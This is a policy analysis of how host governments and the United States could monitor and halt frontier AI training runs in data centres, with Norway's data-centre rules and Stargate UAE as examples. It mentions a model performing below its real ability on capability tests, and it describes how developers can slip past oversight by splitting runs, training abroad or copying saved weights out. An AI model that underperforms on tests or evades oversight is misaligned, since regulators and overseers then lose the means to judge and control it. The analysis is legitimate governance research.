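A government can apply safety obligations to models trained on its territory or to models sold there. A training rule takes effect before the model is finished and covers models that the developer never intends to release, but the developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers would do this to avoid the paper's proposed oversight through compute providers if too few countries adopted it.

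A rule on selling a model applies no matter where the developer trained it, so the developer cannot avoid the rule by moving its chips. It would have to give up the market, which would cost it much more in the European Union than in a country the size of Norway. A small country with a large data centre may therefore have more influence through a rule on training. A rule on sales can also take effect too late, because the developer may already have used a dangerous model internally or had the weights stolen.

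The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to AI sold in the Union. Article 2(1) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market or put AI systems into service there, wherever they are based. It also covers users of AI systems in the Union, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the Union. None of these conditions depends on where a model was trained.

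Article 2(8) goes further and excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Union confirms in recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that the exclusion covers the development of commercial products, and the European Commission reads it the same way in its guidance. The exclusion remains in the current text of the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

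Training is a form of development, so if an American company trained a model in France, released nothing in the Union and copied the weights to Virginia, the Act would impose no obligations on that training run. The Act would apply if the company trained the model in Virginia and sold it in France.

The Act might still cover a developer whose European staff used an unreleased model in their daily work, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union. The rules for the largest models also apply during training if the developer plans to sell in the Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The run in the example, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would pass that threshold on its third day. A developer with no plans for the European market would not have to notify the Commission.

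France might try to fill the gap with a national law on training. The Act could be an obstacle, because an aim stated in its first recital is to prevent member states from restricting the development of AI systems without the Act's authorisation. France could reply that a recital is not binding, that the Act does not cover development before release, and that national security remains a matter for member states. This question is open for every potential host in the Union.

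Norway is in a different position because it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the Union. The EEA extends the Union's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU laws do not apply there until a joint committee incorporates them into the EEA Agreement, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains. In April 2026, 595 legal acts were awaiting incorporation, according to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2026). The committee's list of important newly incorporated acts did not include the AI Act. In June, Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, still described the Act as not incorporated.

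Norway has planned a national law to put the Act into effect, and *AI laws and regulation in Norway*, by the law firm CMS, gave its due date as mid-2026. Until the Act is incorporated, it does not limit the rules Norway can make for training in Narvik. After that, Norway could face the same question as France, because the exclusion for development and the recital on national restrictions would be incorporated with the rest of the text unless the joint committee agreed to an adaptation.

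## What a host authority could require, see and stop

To use its authority over training, a host state needs suitable domestic laws and a way to find out what the chips are doing. Most governments already have several powers over data centres, created to manage land, electricity and network security. Norway is a useful example because it registers data centres, has spent two years trying to ban one use of them and is now considering a licensing scheme. Its requirements are less strict than those of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026).

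### Planning, electricity and registration

In Norway, each municipality decides whether a company may build a data centre there. An energy directorate licenses the electrical infrastructure, and the grid companies decide whether they have enough capacity, according to *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*, a summary by the law firm Schjødt. A municipality can refuse a building, but it usually has to decide long before any training begins. Politicians who wanted a national licence complained that municipalities often do not know who a data centre's customers are.

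Control over electricity is more powerful. In November 2026 the national grid operator, Statnett, paused new reservations for data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). Only 6 of the 24 reservations due by that date could go ahead as normal (Sævold, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, 2026). Data centres already running in Norway have 800 megawatts of capacity, and projects awaiting construction have reserved another 4,200. The state therefore still strongly influences most of the capacity that companies hope to use.

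The Norwegian government's influence over a data centre declines sharply once the site is running. Since July 2026 the government has been able to move a customer up the grid queue for reasons of national security, even if others lose their reservations. But it cannot use this power to take capacity that another customer is already using (CMS, *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation*, 2026). A company that builds in phases could therefore lose the electricity reserved for later phases but keep what its first phase already uses.

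Registration gives the state a list of data centres and their operators. Norway's data centre regulation, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), has a threshold of 0.5 megawatts. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip planned for Narvik, that is about 220 chips, so the regulation covers practically every AI data centre. The operator has to tell the communications authority, Nkom, where the site is, what services it offers, how much power it has contracted for and roughly what share will go to cryptocurrency mining. The operator does not need approval and may start work as soon as it has sent the form.

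Since July 2026, operators have also had to keep current records of their customers' names, contact details and equipment locations. CMS reports that Nkom, the police and two security agencies can demand this information about particular customers, mainly for national security or to prevent and investigate crime. The government worried that people could rent Norwegian servers to attack targets in Norway and abroad, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*. With these powers, officials could confirm that Microsoft is the customer in Narvik but would not learn what it was training.

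The regulation's cybersecurity rules require operators to assess risks, control access and report serious security breaches. If Nkom cannot get adequate answers through its own supervision, it can order an independent audit at the operator's expense. These rules would help protect model weights, and an operator that discovered a theft would probably have to report it. A model that showed dangerous abilities without breaching the data centre's security would not count as an incident.

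In a crisis, Nkom can also order operators to run their services with staff and technical systems in Norway, and after an outage it can tell them which important users to restore first. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 5 percent of its annual turnover. These emergency powers are meant to keep data centres running, and the regulation contains no power to halt a customer's work because of what the customer is computing.

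### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Norway's plan to ban new cryptocurrency-mining centres is a closer precedent for a rule on AI training, because it would allow data centres but prohibit one use of them. Miners earn digital currency by running computers around the clock, which uses a lot of electricity. Parliament asked the government for a ban in 2024, but the number of mining centres has kept growing since then (Kristiansen, 2026, *Krypto-forbud står i stampe*).

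In June 2025 the Norwegian government announced a temporary ban on new data centres that used the most power-intensive cryptocurrency mining technology (Reuters, *Norway plans temporary ban on power-intensive cryptocurrency mining*, 2025). In March 2026 Parliament asked again, this time for a formal bill. The government had still not delivered a ban in August, when nine operators were mining in 13 data centres (Kristiansen, *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget*, 2026). In November the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave mining as an example of a use that is not socially useful. But the government does not plan to define which data centres are useful until autumn 2027 (Tveitdal, *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, 2026).

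A ban on mining is probably easier to agree on than a rule for frontier training, since the government wants as little mining as possible but is keen to attract other data centres. It is also easier to enforce, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that are useless for most other work. A company can train a model on AI chips one day and serve customers with them the next, so an estimate on a registration form of how the chips will be used would soon be out of date.

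Norwegian policy on licences has changed much faster. In July 2026 the previous digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, rejected a licensing scheme and warned that it might breach the law of the European Economic Area (Digi.no, *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre*, 2026). By November the government was aiming to introduce one. On 3 December, five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in Parliament agreed to ask the government to study a national licensing scheme. They also want the government to propose reporting rules so that the authorities know who really owns a data centre, who its customers are and what they use the computing power for (Sævold, *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*, 2026). Parliament has provisionally scheduled the matter for 11 December (Teige, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, 2026).

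The parties are mainly worried about electricity, and their agreement does not mention AI safety. Even so, a duty to report how customers use computing power would give Norway some of the information it needs to regulate training, and a licence would be a natural place for safety conditions.

### Obligations from light to heavy

A host that wanted to regulate frontier training could start by requiring information and add stronger powers later. The table compares six possible obligations with the Norwegian data centre rules.

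| Obligation | What the company would have to do | Norwegian data centre rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identify the operator, the building's owner, the location and the power supply | In force |
| Notice of large training runs | State in advance how many chips a run will use and for how long | None, but parties want reporting on the use of computing power |
| Proof of safety testing | Show test results before continuing a run or moving the weights | None |
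| Incident reports | Report theft of weights or dangerous behaviour by a model | Serious security breaches only |
| Inspection | Give officials access to the halls, staff and records | Supervision and security audits |
| Stop order | Halt a particular training run | None |

The operator can register the site, but the tenant has to describe the planned run and test the model, so a law that applied only to operators would leave those duties out. The host could impose them on the tenant directly, or forbid operators to rent large blocks of chips to anyone who has not accepted the safety rules.

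Giving notice costs a company very little. Safety testing takes time and requires experts whom a small host state may not have. A stop order is far more expensive. At the Carnegie team's figure of almost $200 million in monthly revenue for 100 megawatts, halting a 200-megawatt site for a week would cost more than $90 million. Courts and ministers would probably want good evidence before allowing a stop order, so an authority that had not required notice and testing would find it hard to use one.

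### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A government does not have to collect all this information itself. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers, the companies that make computing capacity available to AI developers, should help regulators in much the same way as banks help to detect money laundering. They describe four roles:

- As securers, providers protect models and data against theft and attack.
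- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of what customers say about their work.
- As enforcers, they limit or withdraw access when a customer breaks the rules.

Providers already have billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use this data to recognise a large training run and estimate its total compute. However, a provider cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a customer's work secret from the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, it might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their work.

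The United States began to put part of this idea into practice with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. A host could copy that rule, and American tenants would then be the foreign customers. But the order is no longer in force (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*), so the most prominent plan for provider reporting has lost its legal basis. Norway's customer records fill the record-keeping role in a modest way, but they include no measure of compute.

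The technology is further along than the law. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models and found that major providers were already using the underlying technology for fifteen of them commercially. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. This would be a serious weakness if a host government had a stake in the AI project its own authority was supposed to regulate.

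The arrangement also works less well when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. In Narvik, Nscale could report on Microsoft. Under the 2025 plan for Stargate UAE, OpenAI would help operate the site as well as use it, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues would still apply the duties to such companies, but an authority would then need an independent check on their records.

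### What meters, networks, logs and inspectors reveal

The simplest independent check is the electricity meter. A 200-megawatt site uses almost 1 percent of Norway's peak demand, so the grid company would almost certainly notice it. Training also has a recognisable pattern of power use. Thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, which can make the site's power use rise and fall every few seconds. Demand for inference usually follows customers' waking hours.

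Neither sign is conclusive. Sudden swings in power use can damage grid equipment, so operators smooth them out with batteries or pointless calculations. A company can also train models at an inference site during its quiet hours. Meter readings are therefore good evidence of the most computing that could have taken place, but weak evidence of what the computing was for.

Network traffic can help a host authority distinguish training from serving customers. During conventional training, much more data moves between the chips inside the building than leaves it, while a site that serves customers constantly exchanges requests and answers with the outside world. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume, timing or immediate destination. An authority that measured only the external cables would miss most of the traffic that distinguishes training, so it would need access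 to the operator's internal network data.

Job logs would be much more informative. Scheduling software records which task ran on which chips and for how long, so an authority could add up the chip-hours used for a single model. However, a large tenant often rents whole machines and runs its own scheduler. The operator may know how much power each machine uses and whether it is working, but not which job it is running. The tenant can also rename a job or divide it into several smaller ones.

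An inspector on site can count the chips, note their serial numbers and look at the cabling, since large training runs need very fast connections between machines. These checks would show whether an operator had hidden half its capacity, but not what a model was learning. The people who could explain that, and the records that would prove it, might be outside the host state, for example in California.

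Remote management makes the problem worse, because local staff may do little more than replace broken parts while engineers abroad run the software. Norway has partly addressed this by requiring operators to have a representative in the country who has the authority and knowledge to answer officials. A host could go further and require operators to keep a copy of the logs on its territory.

Even an inspector with access to the developer can remain uncertain. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to protect information that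 could help its competitors. A host could likewise be unable to publish the evidence it needed to justify a stop order to the public or to other governments.

### How quickly a site reaches a threshold

An authority also has less time than the size of these projects might suggest. Suppose a 200-megawatt site has 70,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second. A chip with a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 would achieve this at 40 percent efficiency, so the example assumes newer hardware than the earlier one of 100,000 chips. The whole site performs 7 × 10^19 operations per second, which gives:

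time to reach 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 / (7 × 10^19) ≈ 1.43 million seconds ≈ 16.5 days

It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 40 hours. Epoch's projection for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE implies faster hardware, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days at the same efficiency.

A monthly bill would reach the customer after such a run had finished. Norwegian operators have up to two weeks to report changes to their registration details. If a host allowed the same delay for reporting a training run, the tenant could complete 85 percent of a 10^26 run, or eight runs of 10^25, before anyone had to tell the authority. The authority would need notice before the run, then frequent usage data to check whether the tenant kept to its plan.

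The total would still show up in the operator's accounts. At this speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $83 million, which an operator would certainly notice. But the operator could not tell from the bill whether the customer had used the chips for one model, ten smaller ones or serving users.

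### Why a power cut is crude and often late

Cutting the power is the bluntest way for an authority to intervene. It requires no knowledge of the software and no cooperation from the tenant. However, disconnecting a site from the grid may not stop it at once, because many data centres have batteries and generators, and some produce their own electricity. At a shared site, a power cut would also interrupt service to every other customer, possibly including hospitals or government agencies.

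A more precise order would tell the operator to withdraw one tenant's access, disconnect that tenant's machines from the network or switch off particular racks. The authority would need the operator's help, and people on site who could carry out the order if managers abroad refused.

Either method stops the chips without destroying the model. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can resume after a fault. If the tenant in the example had copied its latest saved version abroad after 80 percent of the run, it could finish the run in 3.3 days at a site of the same size. The shutdown would have delayed the company, but the host would have lost control of the model.

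A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy in less than three minutes. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

A host could reduce this risk by controlling exports of weights from the start. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, sending the 2 terabytes would take 18.5 days, longer than the training run itself. Engineers would still have enough capacity to give instructions and read results. But a compressed copy would take less time to send, and guards would have to check people for storage devices. The limit would also rule out most work for customers and any training run that regularly exchanged weights with another country. It would therefore suit a site used only for training, and the company would have to accept it before moving in.

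### The trouble with compute thresholds

All these measures require the authority to decide which training runs to cover. Most existing rules use total training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the revoked American order. Compute thresholds are attractive because an authority can estimate the total before a run begins, when there is no model to test.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would now miss many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that in training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the disclosure bad news for international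 agreements based on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that the statement covers most Claude models, not all, and that the largest ones may have used more.

The 70,000-chip site could thus have trained any one of those models in less than 16.5 days without triggering a 10^26 rule. Kaplan attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms, which let developers achieve more with the same compute. A fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the largest runs grow, but if regulators raise it to keep pace, efficient developers can build dangerous models below it.

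A lower threshold covers many more tenants. At the speed in the example, a tenant needs about 12,900 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the site has room for at most five such tenants. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes fewer than 1,300 chips, so the site has room for 54. Many of them would be serving users or training models far from the frontier, and the authority would have to check them all.

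Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. Ansari lists four methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the finished model answers questions. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that extra compute when answering might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. The example site would perform 10^24 operations in four hours.

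The first three methods are a particular problem for a host. A company could do most of the training in Virginia, then bring the weights to Norway and finish there. Norwegian officials would see a small computing job, even if the resulting model were among the most capable in the world. A sensible rule would count the compute already used to produce the model, but the authority would have to rely on the company to report it.

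### Rules based on the developer or the model's abilities

Alternatively, the host could regulate developers instead of individual training runs. It could require any company that trains leading models anywhere to give notice of all substantial training on the host's territory, including experiments. This would cover efficient models and make it pointless to divide a run into smaller jobs. The host would have to define a leading developer, perhaps by annual spending on compute, and it might overlook a new company with few resources but a much better method.

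In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how developers could report their computing use. Each company would keep a database of everything it runs, recording the chip-hours and type of work, and publish how much computing goes to research on more capable models. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat for it to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

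A single host could check only the part of such a database that concerned its own territory. That part would still be useful, because an auditor could compare the developer's entries with the operator's records and electricity meter readings. Anthropic has voluntarily published figures on how it allocates compute and plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A company might withdraw a voluntary offer more readily than it would break the law, so a host could make access for such evaluators a condition of renting chips.

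Rules could also depend on what a model can do. The developer would test the model at set points during training, for example on whether it can break into computer networks, and stricter obligations would apply once it passed a certain level. This addresses the danger much more directly than counting operations. But the tests require access to the model, may miss abilities nobody thought to look for, and can give a false result if the model performs below its real ability.

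A third measure lies between compute and tested abilities. During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss shows how badly it predicts:

loss = −average of ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 (e^2) equally likely pieces. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to set common limits based on loss and other measurements. The companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

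Unlike a compute threshold, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. However, it does not reflect later training, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code or solve scientific problems. It is also comparable between companies only if they measure it on the same text in the same way. A host cannot read the loss from a power meter or an invoice, so it would again need the developer's data.

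Ansari argues that compute thresholds are still useful for initial screening. A host could require tenants to give notice of any run above a low threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, which for most would mean little more than filling in a form. It could then require tests from leading developers and from anyone whose run looked unusual, and reserve inspections and stop orders for models with dangerous test results. If a developer refused to test its model, the authority would have to decide whether the size of the run alone justified stopping it. In the example, it would have less than 40 hours from the start of the run before it reached 10^25 FLOP.

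## How the United States keeps control of chips and operators abroad: Stargate UAE

If a host authority stops a training run, the developer's home government partly determines what happens next. The United States has two main ways to control AI data centres abroad. It decides who may receive advanced chips, and it has legal authority over the American companies that operate and rent the sites. Both apply to Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the companies developed the project in close coordination with the US government.

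### The agreement and the campus

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserve its computing capacity for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to check customers' identities more strictly. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

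Before the campus was built, the UAE therefore accepted limits on who could use it. If it expelled an American tenant, it could offer the machines only to another hyperscaler or to an approved provider.

The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first cluster on the campus, through its subsidiary Khazna. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. The planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are American, and OpenAI is also the tenant. More American companies may join in later phases. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42 was in advanced talks with Google and Microsoft in October 2025.

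G42 is hard to separate from the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls it, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and chairs the country's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. A regulator who wanted to halt work at the site would have to confront one of the most powerful people in the country, but Sheikh Tahnoun could probably have the work stopped without any new law.

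The first 200 megawatts are behind schedule. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, had promised them for that quarter. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave the opening date only as 2026. There is no public evidence that the site was running by early December, though Epoch relied on a year-old satellite image and could have missed an opening.

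### What dispersal would do to oversight

Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The first phase would go ahead with better protection against air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision.

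An Emirati regulator would have the same legal authority over ten sites in the country as over one, but it would need more inspectors and measuring equipment. It would also have to set its thresholds by the total compute used for each model across the country. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied to each site separately, a developer could divide a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four sites, and each would stay below the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

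A stop order would also have to cover every site. Closing one of the four would lengthen the remaining work by only a third if the others stayed as efficient. Dispersal would let the regulator measure traffic on the cables between sites, which have to exchange a lot of data to train a model together. However, sites in the UAE are at most a few hundred kilometres apart, so a company could connect them much more easily than sites on different continents.

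If a data centre were inside a mountain, outsiders would lose more information about it than the Emirati government would. Epoch estimates the size of data centres largely from satellite images, which show little of a hall inside a mountain. If military data were in the same building, the UAE would also have a good reason to refuse foreign inspectors. This would be a serious problem for a treaty whose members had to check each other's enforcement.

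The American government would also have more places to check. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to prevent the diversion of sensitive goods.

### Chip exports before July 2026

An export licence requirement lets the American government examine a sale of chips before they leave the country. Officials can refuse the licence, limit the number of chips or set conditions on who may use them.

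The Biden administration tried to extend this system to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced AI chips sent to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. American companies that wanted the broadest approval would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could have placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The UAE was not in the group, so a company with a million identical chips could have put at most 70,000 there.

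Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, the day the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it, so its limits on placing compute abroad never took effect.

However, the government never completed the legal steps to rescind the rule, as the law firm Covington explains. The worldwide licence requirement is still in the regulations, and BIS chooses where to enforce it, mainly for China and other countries of concern. Norway is not among them, so American chips can currently go to Narvik without a licence. BIS could presumably change that just by enforcing the existing text. This gives the United States a possible way to respond to any host that uses American chips.

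A general replacement for the Diffusion Rule looks unlikely for now. The administration withdrew a draft of a broader chip-export rule in 2026 after news of it became public. In July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Older controls still required licences for chips to the UAE, and the United States issued them slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to monitor compliance.

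Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill about 100 megawatts, or half of the first phase of Stargate UAE. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. American officials reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and by July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42. The United States had held back the project for more than a year without publicly refusing it. It could use similar delays against a host whose safety rules it disliked.

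### The rule of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 the United States published a rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured export category that includes many NATO members. Most countries in this group can receive advanced chips without a licence, subject to controls on particular users and uses. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. The table follows the rule's official text in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

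| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not required | No date |
| G42 and Core42 | Not required | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Not required | No date |
| The investment company MGX | Required, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
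| Other companies, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list | Required | Not applicable |

Core42 is a cloud company in the G42 group. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so a listed company cannot buy chips for an unlisted one.

A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list and would have to apply to import its own chips. The American government can therefore still influence which developers build in the UAE.

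Approved companies also remain subject to American controls on certain uses. Covington describes a May 2025 policy under which a supplier may need a licence if it knows that someone will use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy can also apply to American persons who support such training. It is narrow, but it applies American law directly to AI training in other countries.

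### How much control the United States gave up

Just Security argues that the United States gave up oversight with the July rule. In its view, G42 can now buy millions of chips, build some of the world's largest data centres and host frontier models without the security conditions in the licences for earlier shipments. Those licences also limited remote access from China, and these limits no longer apply. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

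Morgan Lewis reads the same rule much more narrowly, stressing that it does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* likewise objects to press reports that the rule abolished licensing, because BIS must approve recipients by name. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, which is one of the main beneficiaries, has also disputed some of the commentary and expects the rule to strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

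Just Security is right that the United States has lost routine oversight of chip imports for Stargate UAE. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so they can import chips without an official examining each shipment. But the law firms are right that the United States can reverse the change by itself. It wrote the list and can remove names from it, and G42's exemption will end automatically unless BIS announces otherwise. Just Security also considers the decision vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

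How much this power matters depends on how many chips have yet to arrive. Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will grow from the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips in its first phase to about 2 million in January 2028. If that is right, about seven-eighths of its compute will come after the first phase. Ending G42's exemption in April 2027 could therefore hold back most of the project, but it would not switch off the chips already installed.

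G42's partners could also import the remaining chips themselves, because the exemptions for OpenAI and Oracle have no end date. The site would then keep growing, and Americans would own more of the equipment.

### What it would mean for G42 to become American

If G42 and Core42 do not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval to keep their exemption. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

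In international law, a company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated, so selling shares would not necessarily change G42's. G42 could sell 60 percent of its shares to Americans and legally remain Emirati, or reincorporate in Delaware while Sheikh Tahnoun kept control. BIS could accept either change or require both.

Neither would end the UAE's authority over the site. The data halls would remain on Emirati territory, and the government could still inspect them, regulate their use and cut off their electricity, but it would lose influence over G42 as a company.

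The UAE government can now settle a disagreement with G42 informally, because one of its senior members controls the company. If American investors held a majority and appointed the managers, the government would more often need a formal legal order. This might improve regulation, since officials would have less reason to protect the company. But any order would then apply to an American-owned business, and the United States would have stronger grounds to protest.

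If G42's parent company were incorporated in the United States, the UAE would also lose its nationality-based claim to regulate the parent's conduct abroad. That could matter because G42 was expected, under the 2025 agreement, to lead investment in AI infrastructure around the world. The United States would gain the same claim and could demand records from the parent, possibly under the CLOUD Act. It could also subject the parent to its restrictions on American persons who support AI training for Chinese companies. An Emirati subsidiary that ran the Abu Dhabi site would remain an Emirati national, so the group's structure would matter as much as the location of its headquarters.

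The UAE would then be in much the same position as Norway. It would have the land and the electricity, while foreign companies owned the chips, ran the site and decided what to train. G42's Emirati ownership now gives the UAE more than territorial authority over the project, but the United States has made giving up that ownership the simplest way for G42 to keep its access to chips.

### American operators abroad

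Export controls work best before the chips arrive, but US authority over operators also covers machines that are already running. Richardson and colleagues estimate the reach of this authority from the share of investment value abroad that American companies operate, which is 48 percent overall and 56 percent among AI projects.

The team used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. They searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion. They did not count a company as an operator if it only provided money or hardware.

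If one also counts companies that funded, owned or equipped the projects, American companies had some role in projects making up 68 percent of the total value and 93 percent of the value of AI projects. Every AI project for which the team could identify the GPUs used American designs.

The paper combines these results with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. It then calculates the share that American law might reach through territory or operators:

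American reach = share in the United States + share abroad × share of that with American operators

= 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The result is 76 percent of world capacity, or about 80 percent using the figure for AI projects. Epoch's newer estimate for AI chips puts 72 percent of new compute in the United States and 18 percent outside the United States and China. If American companies operate nothing in China, this gives 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48, or about 81 percent.

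These numbers are rough measures of possible legal claims. The search was for "sovereign" projects, so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centres. Many entries are plans, and some may never become working sites, since 12 percent of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The team also had to assume that a dollar of investment buys the same amount of compute everywhere.

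The data end in 2024 and so leave out Stargate UAE, which is their most important limit for current policy. Epoch puts the cost of the site's full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, more than a tenth of the value of all 775 projects. Adding it would raise the American share of the total value from 48 to about 53 percent. The site would count as American because OpenAI and Oracle are its operators, even though G42 is building it and probably owns the chips.

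In Abu Dhabi, the United States could order Oracle to report how much compute OpenAI used, or to withdraw its staff and software, but it could not order Oracle to keep the machines running after the UAE cut off the electricity. Either government could therefore stop the work. The United States could not continue there without Emirati consent, and the UAE would find it very difficult to replace the American companies.

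### What the UAE could order, and whether it wants to

The UAE government has unusually direct control over the power supply because the utilities are state-owned. At full capacity, the 5-gigawatt campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the government withheld that power, the operators could hardly replace it.

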